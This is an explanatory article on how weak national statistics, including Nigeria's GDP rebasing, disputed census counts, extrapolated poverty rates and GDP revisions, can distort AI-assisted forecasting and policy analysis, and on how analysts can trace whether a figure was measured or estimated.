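# How weak national statistics distort AI-driven policy analysis and forecasting

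## What national statistics are and how AI systems use them

National statistics are the figures that a country's statistical office and other public bodies publish about its economy and people, such as output, prices, poverty, population and school enrolment. An analyst who asks an AI chatbot how fast Nigeria's economy grew in 2024 may get the answer 3.38%. That matches the figure in *Rebasing of Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, which Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics released in 2025. But the analyst won't learn from this answer that the bureau had just revised its method, or that it attributes more than two fifths of the economy to informal activity.

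The 3.38% is a published figure, a number that a statistical office or international database reports. The true value is the quantity the office was trying to measure, and usually nobody observes it exactly. The gap between the two depends on how the office produced the figure.

### How statisticians arrive at GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the estimated value of all goods and services that a country produces in a period. Callen's *Gross Domestic Product*, a primer from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes three ways to calculate it. The production approach adds up each producer's value added, which is its sales minus the cost of its inputs. If a mill sells flour for 60 naira to a baker who sells the bread for 100, the mill contributes 60 (ignoring its own inputs) and the baker 40, so GDP rises by 100, not 160. The expenditure approach counts the 100 that the final buyer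 paid. The income approach adds up the wages, rents, interest and profits from production. In theory all three give the same total, but statistical offices work from different and incomplete records for each.

Nigeria's statistics office based its new series on a business census and a farm census with their follow-up surveys, household surveys from 2019 and 2023, and records from ministries, the central bank and pension regulators. It combined these in a table of 46 industries and 217 products that matches what the economy supplies with what buyers use.

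The first result is nominal GDP, a total in current prices. To measure the change in output alone, statisticians remove price changes with an index called a deflator, which leaves real GDP. Excluding taxes on products, Nigeria's nominal GDP rose by 17.8% in 2024 and its real GDP by 3.38%, which implies that prices across the economy rose by about 14%. The price correction is much larger than the growth that remains. If the statistics office had estimated the price rise at 15%, it would have reported real growth of 2.4% from the same nominal totals.

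Real GDP also needs a reference year, whose prices determine how much each industry counts. Rebasing means recalculating GDP with a newer reference year, newer sources and newer weights; Nigeria moved from 2010 to 2019. The pandemic year 2020 makes the role of the weights easy to see. In the new series agriculture grew by 2.66% that year, while industry shrank by 22.72% and services by 5.37%. Industry made up 21.08% of output in 2019, and the weighted sum comes to about −7%. The older series gave industry 27.65% of 2019 output. Apply its shares to the same three growth rates and the economy shrinks by 8.4%. (This is only arithmetic to isolate the weights. The older series also had its own growth rates for each industry.)

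Much of what a statistics office has to estimate lies in the informal economy, the work and business that formal arrangements such as registration, tax and social security do not cover. By definition, GDP covers all production, formal or informal, and even illegal trade between willing parties. Callen nevertheless lists black-market activity among the things GDP leaves out, and many people assume it leaves out informal work in general. The UN Statistics Division's *Informal economy*, a chapter drafted for the new world manual on national accounts, calls that assumption a misconception. In practice, informal production is hard to measure because people such as street traders file no accounts. Nigeria's head of national accounts told Africa Check, in *Nigeria rebases its economy again* (2025), that the office had tried to capture even nomadic cattle herders. The revised estimate for livestock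 rose by 458%, which gives some idea of how much the previous method had missed. The office now puts the informal sector at 42.5% of GDP.

Rich countries' statistics have gaps too. Riley (2025), in *It's Time to Modernize Measures of Growth*, argues that the standard measures lag behind the digital economy, so estimates of the world's economies may be off by trillions of dollars. The United Nations' *System of National Accounts, 2025* is the first update of its national accounting manual since 2008, and Nigeria's new series still follows the 2008 edition.

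### Poverty rates, censuses and administrative data

A poverty rate starts with a household survey, in which interviewers ask a sample of families what they earn, spend and consume. The World Bank's *Behind the numbers* describes the next steps. Analysts add up each household's consumption, including food it grew itself, though in most high-income countries they use income instead. Analysts then adjust for inflation and for differences in the cost of living between countries, and count the people who fall below a line, currently $3.00 a day per person for extreme poverty. By this measure, 831 million people are extremely poor. Survey designs and questions differ between countries and over time, so two poverty rates may not measure quite the same thing.

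Surveys in turn depend on a census, the count of everyone in a country. The census gives the population by age, sex and place, which is the denominator of every per-person figure. It also provides the sampling frame, the list of areas or households from which later surveys draw their samples. When the National Bureau of Statistics surveyed Nigerian living standards in 2009 and 2010, it chose households from areas that officials had mapped for the 2006 census. According to the Population Reference Bureau's *The Nigerian Census* (2006), that census was marked by protests, boycotts, charges of fraud and at least 15 deaths.

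Many countries lack a recent census. The UN Statistics Division's *Results from the Third UNSD Survey on the 2020 Round* (2025) found that 204 countries or areas held a census between 2015 and 2024, covering 85% of the world's population, down from 93% in the previous decade. UNFPA (2026), the UN's population agency, notes in its evaluation of the round that another 35 held none. When the last census is old, officials estimate the current population by projecting forward from it, and any error in the assumed births, deaths or migration grows over time.

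Administrative data are records that public bodies keep while running services. ADR UK's *What is administrative data?* gives exam results, hospital visits and tax records as examples. These data are cheap and frequent, but the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Quality Assurance of Administrative Data (QAAD)* (2015) points out that their statistical use is secondary. A clinic, for example, keeps its register to run its services. Rates calculated from administrative data also depend on census-based population projections. Suppose a district's clinics report 90,000 vaccinated infants and the official projection is 100,000 infants. The published coverage is 90%. If the district actually has 120,000 infants, coverage is 75%, even though every clinic reported correctly.

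### Random error, bias and three kinds of weak figure

Errors in such figures behave in two different ways. Random error falls on either side of the true value and averages out over many figures. Suppose 40% of a country's people are poor. If surveyors pick 1,000 people purely by chance, they will seldom find exactly 40%, but about 19 such surveys in 20 will land between 37% and 43%, and the average of many will come very close to 40%. A sample four times as large halves the spread. (Real surveys usually interview clusters of neighbours, which widens it.)

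Bias shifts estimates in one direction and does not average out. In the same country of one million people, 400,000 of them poor, suppose the sampling frame leaves out new settlements where 100,000 people live, 70,000 of them poor. The frame then contains 900,000 people, of whom 330,000 are poor, or 36.7%. Survey estimates from that frame will centre on 36.7% instead of the true 40%, and interviewing more people will narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias.

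A published figure can be weak because someone imputed it, because a revision is still to come, or because politics shaped it.

Imputation means filling a gap with a value from a rule or model instead of a measurement. Few poor countries survey households every year, so the World Bank updates the last survey. It adjusts everyone's income or consumption by the growth rate of real GDP per person, or of household consumption in the national accounts, and recounts the poor. This assumes that everyone's welfare grows at the same rate, so if growth went mainly to the better-off, the estimated poverty rate will be too low. Errors in GDP growth also distort the estimate.

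A revision changes a figure after its first release. The later figure is usually better, but analysts and models may already have used the earlier one. For example, Nigeria raised its nominal GDP figure for 2019 by 41.7% when it rebased six years later.

Politics shapes a figure when officials alter it, suppress it, or underfund or pressure the office that produces it. In *Instilling Trust through Statistics*, Kroese (2025), the IMF's chief statistician, recalls that by 2007 private analysts put Argentina's inflation at up to three times the official rate. Kroese blames chronic underfunding as well as interference, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. The resulting error is almost always a bias, since a government under pressure over inflation has no reason to overstate it. A single number can contain several kinds of error. For instance, the World Bank might carry a poverty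 rate forward using a growth rate that a ministry inflated and that the statistical office will later revise.

### Where AI systems meet the figures

One way AI systems use national statistics is in predictive models, which learn to estimate one figure, the training target, from others. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model at the European Central Bank (ECB). It forecasts euro area inflation from about 60 variables, including wages, selling-price expectations and measures of economic activity. The method, a quantile regression forest, grows many decision trees on past data and finds the past periods that most resemble the present. The spread of what followed in those periods gives a range of likely outcomes as well as a central forecast. The ECB has used the model in preparing monetary policy since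 late 2022 and has recently begun to use the same method for nowcasts of GDP, which estimate a present or very recent value that the statistical office has not yet published. The model learns how published figures have moved together, including any errors they share.

Some published statistics are model outputs. For countries with no survey data, the World Bank predicts household welfare from factors that correlate with poverty, and the results enter the same global database as the measured poverty rates. A new model trained on that database learns partly from another model's predictions unless its developers separate them from the measured rates.

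Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. They receive national statistics as words and tables. A model may have learned a growth rate from thousands of web pages of different dates, or it may look the number up when a user asks. Both methods can produce errors. Kroese reports that when asked for a table of growth rates from the IMF's latest *World Economic Outlook*, leading models returned mostly numbers that were close but incorrect, even when users gave them the source. The IMF's response is a tool called StatGPT. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to have a language model fetch the exact published figure instead of generating one. Exact retrieval prevents copying errors but does not correct errors made by the statistical office.

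The third route is scoring, in which people judge a forecast by comparing it with the outcome, which is nearly always another published figure. Arce and colleagues did this for 2025. In the second and fourth quarters, their model's range for core inflation, which excludes energy and food, lay mostly or wholly above the ECB's own projections, and published inflation came out 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. This check is fairly reliable for euro area inflation, which statisticians measure monthly and seldom revise much, but less so for GDP, because a forecast that misses the first release may prove right after the revision. Bias is a worse problem still when it affects both training and scoring. A model trained and tested on Argentina's official inflation series could have scored well while its estimates were far from the prices Argentines were paying.

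### Who uses such systems

Central banks have gone furthest in using AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), a survey by the SEACEN Centre, a training centre for Asia-Pacific central banks, 17 of the 19 institutions that replied were using AI tools. Eleven named their macroeconomic research and modelling departments as users. That is a firmer figure than the summary's 95% for economic analysis and forecasting, which would be 18 institutions, more than use AI at all, and so probably includes plans. Fourteen other institutions did not reply, and they may well be less advanced. Central Banking's benchmarking exercise *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* (2026) found that most economics departments were adding machine learning or AI to traditional models rather than replacing them. *Data science in central banking* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements,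 which serves central banks, reports that they are also using language models to produce statistics.

In the examples they have published, international organisations and researchers use AI more for reading documents than for forecasting. UNFPA's evaluators ran AI tools on more than 1,300 documents for their review of census support. *The Impact of Questionnaire Design on Global Poverty*, a set of slides by a World Bank economist, describes a database of more than 200 questions on how countries construct their poverty figures. An AI algorithm helps fill in the database by reading survey reports.

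Finance ministries and budget agencies mostly use AI to forecast and monitor. *AI in public financial management* (OECD, 2025) reports that Sweden's financial management authority built a GDP forecasting tool that shows how much each variable contributes to the result, and that the tool beat the country's official pre-pandemic forecasts. South Korea's dBrain+ system applies AI to data from 63 government systems to detect fiscal risks. Ministries have been slower to let AI write fiscal reports, which the OECD attributes partly to concerns about accuracy and accountability for mistakes.

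## Checking whether a figure was measured or estimated

Anyone who signs an AI-assisted report is responsible for its numbers, and for many countries some of those numbers are estimates. International databases often list these in the same columns as measured values. To tell them apart, an analyst has to find the last survey or census behind a figure, the method used to project it forward, and any flag or footnote in the database.

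### Tracing a figure back to its source

The date of the last survey or census shows how old the information is. One World Bank estimate put Nigeria's poverty rate for 2022 at 34.8%. *The State of Development Data* (Prinsloo and Stacy, 2026) explains that this rate came from a 2018 household survey, so the estimate could reflect the pandemic's effects on Nigerian families only through the national accounts. Such dates are usually easy to find. The World Development Indicators, the World Bank's general database, include a country table with the latest census and household survey and the edition of the national accounts manual in use.

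The method shows which assumptions were used to produce the database's figures after that date. For poverty rates, the assumption is that everyone's welfare grew in line with the national accounts. The World Bank's *Calculating global and regional estimates*, a chapter in the 2022 edition of its handbook (since replaced by a newer edition), works through an Ethiopian survey from 2015–16, in which 30.8% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day, the poverty line at the time. The national accounts grew by 14.5% between the survey and 2018, so the Bank multiplied everyone's consumption by 1.145. This moved everyone who had been living on between $1.88 and $2.15 a day above the line and lowered the poverty rate to 22.3%, without any new interviews.

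For a year between two surveys, the Bank interpolates by estimating poverty from both and giving more weight to the nearer one. If the first survey is two years away and the second is one year away, their weights are one third and two thirds. For the 2022 edition's global total, it assigned countries with no usable survey their region's average rate. It now uses a model's prediction instead. Regional totals mix all these kinds of estimate. The Bank publishes a regional total if surveys within three years of the date cover half the region's population, so the other half may live in countries with older surveys or none.

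Flags in a database show which values its own staff estimated. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* database gives the last year of actual data for each series, and later values are estimates or projections. *Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2026), an IMF guidance note, tells staff to separate official statistics, data from other sources and their own estimates in the tables of country reports. If staff estimated past values, an annex should explain why they didn't use the official ones.

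But flags seldom show what happened before a figure reached the database. In *GDP numbers in poor countries are usually fake*, Oks describes the economic historian Morten Jerven's visit to Zambia's statistics office in the 2000s. Jerven found regular and reliable data only for government finances and copper. The office assumed that construction grew as fast as cement production and imports, and that shops and transport grew as fast as farming and copper. Most of Zambia's GDP was imputed, but as an official statistic it would have carried no flag. Flags also get lost when figures are copied into files with columns only for country, year and value, and forecasting models often train on such files.

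If the documentation doesn't show whether a figure was measured or estimated, the analyst can compare databases. According to Oks, the Maddison Project, a collection of long-run GDP series, shows Nigerian GDP per person rising by 21% between 1990 and 2000, while the World Bank shows it falling by 10%. At least one figure must be badly wrong. Agreement between databases is weaker evidence of accuracy, because they borrow data from each other. When the World Bank's own database lacks national accounts data, for example, the Bank's poverty team uses the *World Economic Outlook* or the Maddison Project.

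### How common the gaps are

Old surveys are normal in poorer countries. Prinsloo and Stacy (May 2026) report that, across low- and middle-income economies, the median date of the latest survey is 2019 for labour force, 2020 for poverty and 2015 for health. In nearly six out of ten of these economies, the last poverty survey is more than five years old. Labour, health, business, agriculture and poverty surveys are all over five years old in more than 30 economies, and four of the five are in another 46. A chatbot's answer about child malnutrition in a typical one of these countries therefore rests on data from about 2015, whatever year the user asked about.

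Statistical offices publish GDP more often, but many follow old rules. Prinsloo and Stacy count 52 economies that still use the 1993 edition of the national accounts manual, two editions behind the current one. Updating the methods can change the result substantially. Ghana's GDP estimate rose by more than 60% when it did so in 2010. Akbal and Giannone (2026), in *Nowcasting Low-Income Countries Through Global Linkages*, found that 34% of economies published only annual GDP in 2025. If a chatbot quotes quarterly growth for one of these countries, the number was either estimated outside the statistics office or made up. Outside estimates may become more common, since Akbal and Giannone's model estimates the missing quarters from regional and global data.

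In 2012 the economist Alwyn Young compared the GDP series that the UN published for 47 sub-Saharan countries, covering 1991 to 2004, with the data that the UN had received. It had received data for just under half of the 1,410 observations. For 15 countries with seemingly complete series, it had received no constant-price data, which are needed to calculate real growth, so every growth rate in those series was imputed. Young also examined the Penn World Tables, which economists use to compare living standards. Of the 45 countries with international price data there, 24 had never had the price survey that such data should come from.

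Young's count shows that a complete column in a database is no evidence that anyone measured its values. It does not establish Oks's conclusion that most of the UN series consists of vague guesses, because a government may have had data that it never sent, and the UN may have taken some values from other publications.

Later evidence, less direct than Young's, suggests that progress has been slow. On the World Bank's older Statistical Capacity Indicator, which runs from 0 to 100, African countries averaged 58.2 in 2004 and 61.4 in 2019. International organisations still fill some gaps themselves. Oks reports that the IMF and the World Bank rely on staff estimates for Eritrea. For Afghanistan under the Taliban, the Bank asked a few dozen businesses how they were doing and checked the answers against customs data. Databases may also come to hold more estimates even as surveys improve. In September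 2024 the World Bank (2024) began publishing poverty nowcasts up to the current year for individual countries, although its latest regional figures for sub-Saharan Africa stopped at 2019 for lack of recent surveys.

### Fifteen million people in Nigeria

Nigeria allows a direct test of extrapolation, because a survey later covered a year that the World Bank had already estimated. The extrapolation put poverty in 2022 at 34.8%, almost unchanged from the 34.2% measured in 2018. The survey put it at 41.8%, a rise of 7.6 percentage points over the four years.

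The two numbers alone don't show where the extrapolation went wrong. Growth may have gone mainly to better-off households, or official GDP growth may have been too high. The surveys may also differ from each other, as they already had in Nigeria. According to a post on the World Bank's blog, the 2009–10 and 2018–19 surveys there recorded consumption, especially of food, so differently that the Bank's economists had to impute the trend between them. A survey-based rate is better evidence than an extrapolated one, but two survey-based rates aren't always comparable enough to show a trend.

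Converting the gap into a number of people requires a population total, and published totals differ. Nairametrics, a Nigerian business news site, found two for 2022, 216.7 million from UNFPA and about 202 million from the World Bank. The seven-point gap equals 15.2 million people using UNFPA's total and 14.1 million using the World Bank's. Using UNFPA's total, a government that planned for the extrapolated rate would have budgeted for 75 million poor people, while the survey implied 91 million.

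### How many Nigerians there are

Nigeria's population totals of 182 million and 242.578 million are both projections. The last census, in 2006, counted 140 million people, and in September 2025 the Nigerian Tribune's *Two decades, no headcount* described a government still planning without a newer one. The National Population Commission announced the total of 182 million some years after the census, and MercatorNet noted that it started from the 2006 count. The larger total is the IMF's figure for 2026, and nobody knows the population as precisely as its three decimals suggest. Reaching it from 140 million in 20 years requires growth of 2.8% a year. At 2.3%, the total would be about 221 million. If the 2006 count was 10% too high, every projection that starts from it is also 10% too high.

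Population figures also affect the estimated poverty rate. In sub-Saharan Africa, the World Bank extrapolates poverty rates using GDP per person because household consumption data are sparse there. Suppose real GDP grows by 3.4%. If the population grows by 2.8%, GDP per person rises by 0.6%, but if the population grows by only 2.3%, it rises by 1.1% and the estimated poverty rate falls further. An overcount that stays at the same percentage every year doesn't affect this growth rate, but it still inflates the number of poor people.

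There is good reason to doubt Nigeria's 2006 census, because federal money and political representation depend on population and every state gains from a higher count. The dispute is older than the present states. Stears' *Nigeria does not have 180 million people* says that a count in the early 1960s showed the South overtaking the North, and that a recount then found about eight million more people in the North. In 2006 the census counted 75 million people in the North and 65 million in the South, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *Objections Surface Over Nigerian Census Results* (2007). Lagos State rejected its figure of 9.0 million and put forward its own count of 17.6 million. ThisDay's *What is the Population of Nigeria?* (2025) notes that Bola Tinubu, now Nigeria's president, was the governor who called for the census to be discarded.

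Nash (2024) argues in *Nigeria's official population (~220-230 million) may be significantly inflated* that the true total could be 170–180 million. Nash calls the investigation very shallow but cites several kinds of evidence. The first page of the 2006 census form had room for nine household members, and in some southern states every household reported exactly nine. Researchers using satellite images judged that the census had considerably overstated the urban population, mainly in the North. Nash also cites two independent counts. About 104 million Nigerians had a national identification number by the end of 2023, and about 154 million phone subscriptions remained after the authorities required owners to link them to such a number. Both counts are compatible with a population of either 175 million or 225 million, because many people have not enrolled and many others own several SIM cards.

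Some replies to Nash give reasons to doubt a national overcount. One commenter found that figures from the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that counts household members in order to hand out bed nets, were quite a bit higher than the official ones, except in Bauchi state. Households can get more nets by claiming more members, though the charity limits the nets per household and a second team checks some of the data. Another commenter, who runs health centres, warned that counting houses from satellite images gives no reliable total, because the number of people per house varies so much. Lagos's complaint that it was undercounted also fits badly with a national overcount, though the state had its own reasons to exaggerate. The official projection for Lagos in 2023 was 15.8 million, still lower than the state's own count for 2006.

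This evidence is enough to distrust the population figures for individual states, but not to replace the national total with 175 million, because some states' figures may be too high and others too low. Dividing the same GDP by 175 million people instead of 225 million raises GDP per person by 29%. An analyst can run the calculation with both totals and see whether the conclusion changes. For the poverty gap in 2022 it hardly does, because seven points would still be 12 million people in a population of 170 million.

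Other countries show how large projection errors can be. Asterisk's *Why Governments Can't Count* reports that Paraguay's 2022 census found 6.1 million people, 1.4 million fewer than officials had projected from the 2012 census. If the new count is right, the projection was 23% too high after only ten years. The error was smaller in El Salvador, where Nash notes that the 2024 census, the first in 17 years, came out about 5% below the UN's projection. Nigeria's next census may not end the argument, since the incentives remain. In Biometric Update's *Nigeria may have got its population wrong for two decades*, the head of the census commission hopes that biometric registration will stop the regions from accusing each other of counting fish and cows.

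### What ratings of statistical systems measure

Tracing figures one by one takes time, but a high rating for a country's whole statistical system doesn't make it safe to skip the check. The World Bank's Statistical Performance Indicators give each country an overall score from 0 to 100, based on 51 indicators in five groups. These cover data use, services such as online access, the statistics the country produces, sources such as surveys and censuses, and the laws, money and methods that support the work. A low score is a good reason to trace a country's figures carefully. Scores tend to rise with income, but Prinsloo and Stacy name Burkina Faso, Senegal and Uzbekistan among the countries that perform as well as much richer ones.

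The IMF grades countries' data from A to D in the reports that follow its regular reviews of their economies. A means the data are adequate for the IMF's analysis, B means they are broadly adequate, C means shortcomings somewhat hamper the analysis, and D means they significantly hamper it. Staff answer a questionnaire on five areas (national accounts, prices, government finance, the external sector, and money and banking) and on whether these are consistent with each other. Each area's grade is the median of its answers, although staff can override it if they explain why. According to the IMF's own guidance note, grades under the earlier system were too favourable, partly because staff worried about their relations with governments.

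The IMF's *Nigeria* (2026), published in June, gives the country's statistics an overall grade of C. National accounts and prices each received a B, up from C in the IMF's 2025 report, after Nigeria rebased its GDP and its price index. Consistency between areas fell from B to C, and the other three areas stayed at C. Within national accounts, staff gave coverage a C, and frequency and timeliness an A. The median is B, so prompt publication made up for incomplete coverage. The IMF also states that its staff used no estimates in place of official statistics, so readers don't need to check individual figures for staff estimates. It judges labour data to have severe shortcomings because the definition of unemployment keeps changing, so a model trained on Nigeria's unemployment series would learn from figures that don't all measure the same thing.

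India shows how a grade can go out of date. Scroll's *India’s GDP, other national accounts data given ‘C’ grade by IMF* reports that the IMF gave India's national accounts a C in its 2025 review because of methodological weaknesses such as an old base year. India's overall grade was B, according to Free Press Journal's *Strong Economic Performance Has Benefited From Sound Macroeconomic Policies* (2025). India has since updated its GDP method, and The New Indian Express' *IMF backs India's updated GDP methodology, calls revision 'welcome development'* (2026) reports that the IMF says the new method follows best practice. An analyst who finds the C grade has to check which GDP series it refers to.

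Neither rating gives a margin of error. The World Bank scores statistical capacity and practice, while the IMF grades how well the data serve its own analysis. According to the guidance note, the IMF grades are not meant to test whether a country follows the latest statistical standards. In its example, a country's GDP base year is more than ten years old. If the structure of the economy has barely changed, staff may find the data broadly adequate, but in a fast-changing economy the same base year might earn a C. The graded areas also exclude household surveys and population. Nigeria's C therefore gives no indication that its poverty rate for 2022 was seven points too low, or that its population figure may be wrong by tens of millions.

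## Checking how far a figure may be revised

A country's ratings don't give a margin of error, but past revisions can supply part of one, because their size shows how far a new figure may still change. This margin is incomplete, because an activity that no survey covers will be missing from the revised figures too.

Routine revisions add more complete data for the same quarter or year and usually change a growth rate by about a percentage point. Rebasing can raise the level of GDP by half or more in a day.

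### Routine revisions

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP, about one, two and three months after the quarter ends. In the first it fills gaps with trend projections, because some source data have not yet arrived. It revises recent years every September, and about every five years it carries out a comprehensive update that also changes definitions and methods. For the first quarter of 2026, BEA (2026) published growth rates of 2.0%, 1.6%, 2.1% and 2.5% between April and September. Anyone who quotes one of the four is quoting an official figure, so the number needs its vintage, meaning the state of the series on a given date. (US quarterly growth is an annual rate. A rate of 2.0% means that output rose by about 0.5% during the quarter.)

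*Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) compares BEA's successive estimates for 1999 to 2022. Its main measure is the mean absolute revision, the average size of a change regardless of direction. Between the first and second estimates, it was 0.47 percentage points for nominal GDP growth and 0.45 for real growth. Between the first and latest estimates, it was 1.21 points for real growth. Upward and downward changes cancelled out, averaging 0.00. BEA's first estimates therefore contain considerable random error, but no visible bias compared with its later ones.

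Fixler and colleagues also turn the record of past revisions into a range. Revisions to real growth between the first and second estimates averaged +0.10 points, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.59. If revisions follow a normal distribution, 90% should fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, or between −0.87 and +1.07 points. The same calculation for revisions from the first estimate to the latest, with a standard deviation of 1.56, gives about 2.6 points either way. The 90% range for a first estimate of 3.4% is therefore about 0.8% to 6.0%. The pandemic quarters widen this range, so it is probably too wide for calm periods.

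Revisions shrink when source data arrive sooner. The Census Bureau began delivering trade and inventory data earlier from 2015, and the average change between the first and second estimates of nominal growth fell from 0.45 points in 2010–2014 to 0.31 in 2015–2019. Revisions to Canada's monthly GDP, by contrast, have been much larger on average since the pandemic, according to an analysis by the financial group Desjardins reported in The Canadian Press' *These economists are worried Canada has a data quality problem* (2026). An analyst should therefore use a recent revision record, and should be suspicious if it shows very few or very small revisions. An office that receives no new data has nothing to revise, so its figures can look stable for years until a rebasing.

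### The US growth figure that Trump called fake

On 29 October 2026, five days before the midterm elections, BEA estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%. On 25 November it raised the figure to 4.3%. The next day President Trump, whose party had lost both houses of Congress in the elections, wrote that the earlier number was "FAKE" and asked for an investigation of what he called a "massive, and purposeful, error". Boak (2026), in *Trump calls the pre-election GDP figures 'fake' and demands an investigation*, notes that BEA revises its data on a schedule that does not depend on the political calendar.

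The economist Menzie Chinn replied the same day, in Econbrowser's *Trump on Economic Statistics* (2026), that the change was not too extraordinary because 0.9 points is just inside twice the average revision of 0.47. That average is for nominal growth, while the dispute was about real growth. Twice the average for real growth is exactly 0.90, so Chinn's conclusion hardly changes. Under the normal distribution that Fixler and colleagues use, a revision of at least 0.9 points in either direction would occur in about one quarter in eight, or once every two years. BEA had already cut its estimate for the last quarter of 2025 by 0.7 points, according to its *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026).

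The size of a revision can't rule out a deliberate error, since an official could also falsify a figure by half a point. The release documents are better evidence. *Trump calls GDP "fake." His White House called it a surge* (Hanson, 2026) found that BEA had listed 25 November as the release date in February. BEA's technical notes trace most of the change to a revised price index for software publishing, revised retail data and new energy figures. A Census Bureau survey had the opposite effect, lowering the estimate for health care. The November release also contained the first estimate of gross domestic income, which BEA builds largely from different sources, and it showed growth of 4.4%. Hanson also notes that the White House had celebrated the 3.4% figure before the election. BEA's third estimate is due on 23 December and may change the figure again.

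### Why rebasing changes the level more than the growth rate

Most poorer countries can't afford to survey the whole economy every year. The Center for Global Development's *Good Data Matters*, a blog post from a think tank on poverty and aid, describes what they do instead. The statistics office measures the economy thoroughly in one reference year, often with a business census. For later years, it uses smaller surveys to estimate how fast each activity has grown and applies that growth to the reference-year value. New kinds of businesses have no reference-year value to grow from, so most of their output stays out of GDP until the next rebasing. Nigeria still used 1990 as its reference year in early 2014, and its GDP figures largely missed mobile phones and the film industry.

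Suppose the old series shows farms producing 60 and services 40, for a GDP of 100. A new business census finds another 60 in services, which raises GDP to 160. If farm output grows by 2% a year and services by 6%, the economy grows by 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.6% under the old shares. Under the new shares, 37.5% for farms and 62.5% for services, it grows by 4.5%. The census has raised the level of GDP by 60% but the growth rate by only 0.9 percentage points. If it had raised both industries' output by 60%, growth would not have changed. Missing output affects growth only by changing the industries' shares or how fast each one grows.

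Nigeria's 2025 rebasing had a similar effect. It raised the level of GDP by 41.7%, but the new industry shares changed growth in 2020 by only about 1.4 percentage points.

Growth in the years before the rebasing is harder to determine. In April 2014 Nigeria moved its reference year from 1990 to 2010, which raised its GDP estimate by 89%. If the activities missing from the old series already made up the same share of the economy in 1990, the old growth rates were right. If they all appeared after 1990, the old series understated growth by about 3.2% a year for 20 years, because 1.032^20 is about 1.89. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. A census taken in the new reference year doesn't measure when the activities appeared, so statisticians have to make an assumption when they recalculate the earlier years.

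### Ghana and the arithmetic of ratios

On 5 November 2010, Ghana's statistics office announced that it had revised GDP up by more than 60%. Prinsloo and Stacy attribute three quarters of the increase, equal to about 45% of the old GDP, to services. The office had added data from an industrial census, value added tax records and household surveys, and had modernised its classification of service industries.

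Revising GDP upward lowers every ratio to GDP without changing the government's debts. If GDP is revised from 100 to 160, a debt of 60 goes from 60% of GDP to 37.5%, and tax revenue of 16 goes from 16% to 10%. The government then looks less indebted but worse at collecting taxes. Nigeria's upward revision of 41.7% lowers every ratio to its 2019 GDP by 29%, so a debt ratio of 40% becomes 28%. A model that uses debt ratios to predict a crisis would register a sharp improvement even though the debt was unchanged.

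Rebasing can also move a country across an income threshold. The Center for Global Development estimates that Liberia, Burkina Faso and Mali would have left the low-income group if they had updated their reference years. Leaving the group could cost a government cheap loans and grants. The think tank extrapolates from a handful of countries where GDP had been underestimated by about 3% for every year since the last update. It found these countries by searching the internet, and warns that large revisions are more newsworthy and so easier to find.

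Nigeria's revisions show how rough the rule is. Under the rule, moving the reference year from 1990 to 2010 should have raised GDP by 60%, and moving it from 2010 to 2019 should have raised it by 27%. The actual increases were 89% and 41.7%. An old reference year is good evidence that published GDP is too low, but the rule can't provide a better figure to replace it.

### Joining series with different reference years

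After a rebasing, a country may recalculate only a few earlier years. An analyst who needs a longer series then has to join the old figures to the new ones, and without an adjustment, the rebasing looks like growth. In the following example, GDP grows by 4% every year, and a rebasing in 2019 raises its level by 60%.

| Year | Old series | New series | Joined as published | Linked in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
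| 2018 | 100 | – | 100 | 160 |
| 2019 | 104 | 166.4 | 104 | 166.4 |
| 2020 | – | 173.1 | 173.1 | 173.1 |

The joined column shows growth of 66% in 2020. To link the series, the analyst divides the new figure for 2019 by the old one, which gives 1.6, and multiplies the old figures for all earlier years by 1.6. Growth is then 4% throughout. Linking assumes that the missing activities were always the same share of GDP, so it keeps the old growth rates, including any errors in them.

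International databases have joined old and new series badly. Nigeria's rebased series of 2014 went back only to 2010. Jerven (2016), in *Discrepancies*, compared the World Bank's Nigerian series before and after the Bank adopted the new figures. Estimated growth for 2004 rose from an already high 10% to 34%, which Jerven calls wholly implausible, and growth for 1986 changed from 3% to −9%. Average growth since 1960 was 4.1% in one version and 4.2% in the other, so checking the long-run average would have missed the problem. Because Nigeria is so large, the new figures also raised 2004 growth for the whole of sub-Saharan Africa from 6% to 10%. Training a model on this series would fit it to a boom that mostly did not happen.

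Joining figures from different releases can go wrong even when coverage stays the same, because real GDP is measured in the prices of a reference year, and that year changes. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) reports that revisions changed US real GDP growth over four quarters by as much as 15.1 percentage points. The preprint attributes the largest change to a benchmark update in 2023, but it appears to come from an earlier change of reference year. BEA's first figure for the first quarter of 2009 was $11,341 billion in 2000 prices, and its first figure for the first quarter of 2010 was $13,255 billion in 2005 prices. Comparing the two gives growth of 16.9%. The current series, which has both quarters in the same prices, gives 1.7%. The difference is 15.1 points, the same as the preprint's largest revision.

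Most of that "revision" is the rise in prices between 2000 and 2005. A forecaster who took both quarters from BEA's April 2010 release would have calculated growth of about 2.5%, so the actual revision was less than a point. Other results in the preprint fit this explanation. The largest revision is 11.1 points for the personal consumption price index, whose reference year also changes, but only 0.35 for the consumer price index, which kept the same reference period. Readers of the preprint should check whether this error also affected its comparison of models trained on first-release and revised data.

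India's new GDP method creates the same risk for anyone who combines figures downloaded before and after the change. The safest remedy is to take the whole series from one release. If the new series doesn't go back far enough, the analyst can link it to the old one in a year that both cover, and note the year.

### Why databases disagree about the same year

Jerven attributes disagreements between databases to clerical errors, negotiation over which figures to use, and revisions that reach them at different times or not at all. A country's statistics office may have published a new series that the World Bank's economists still doubt. The Bank may also have entered a forecast for a missing year and never replaced it with the official figure.

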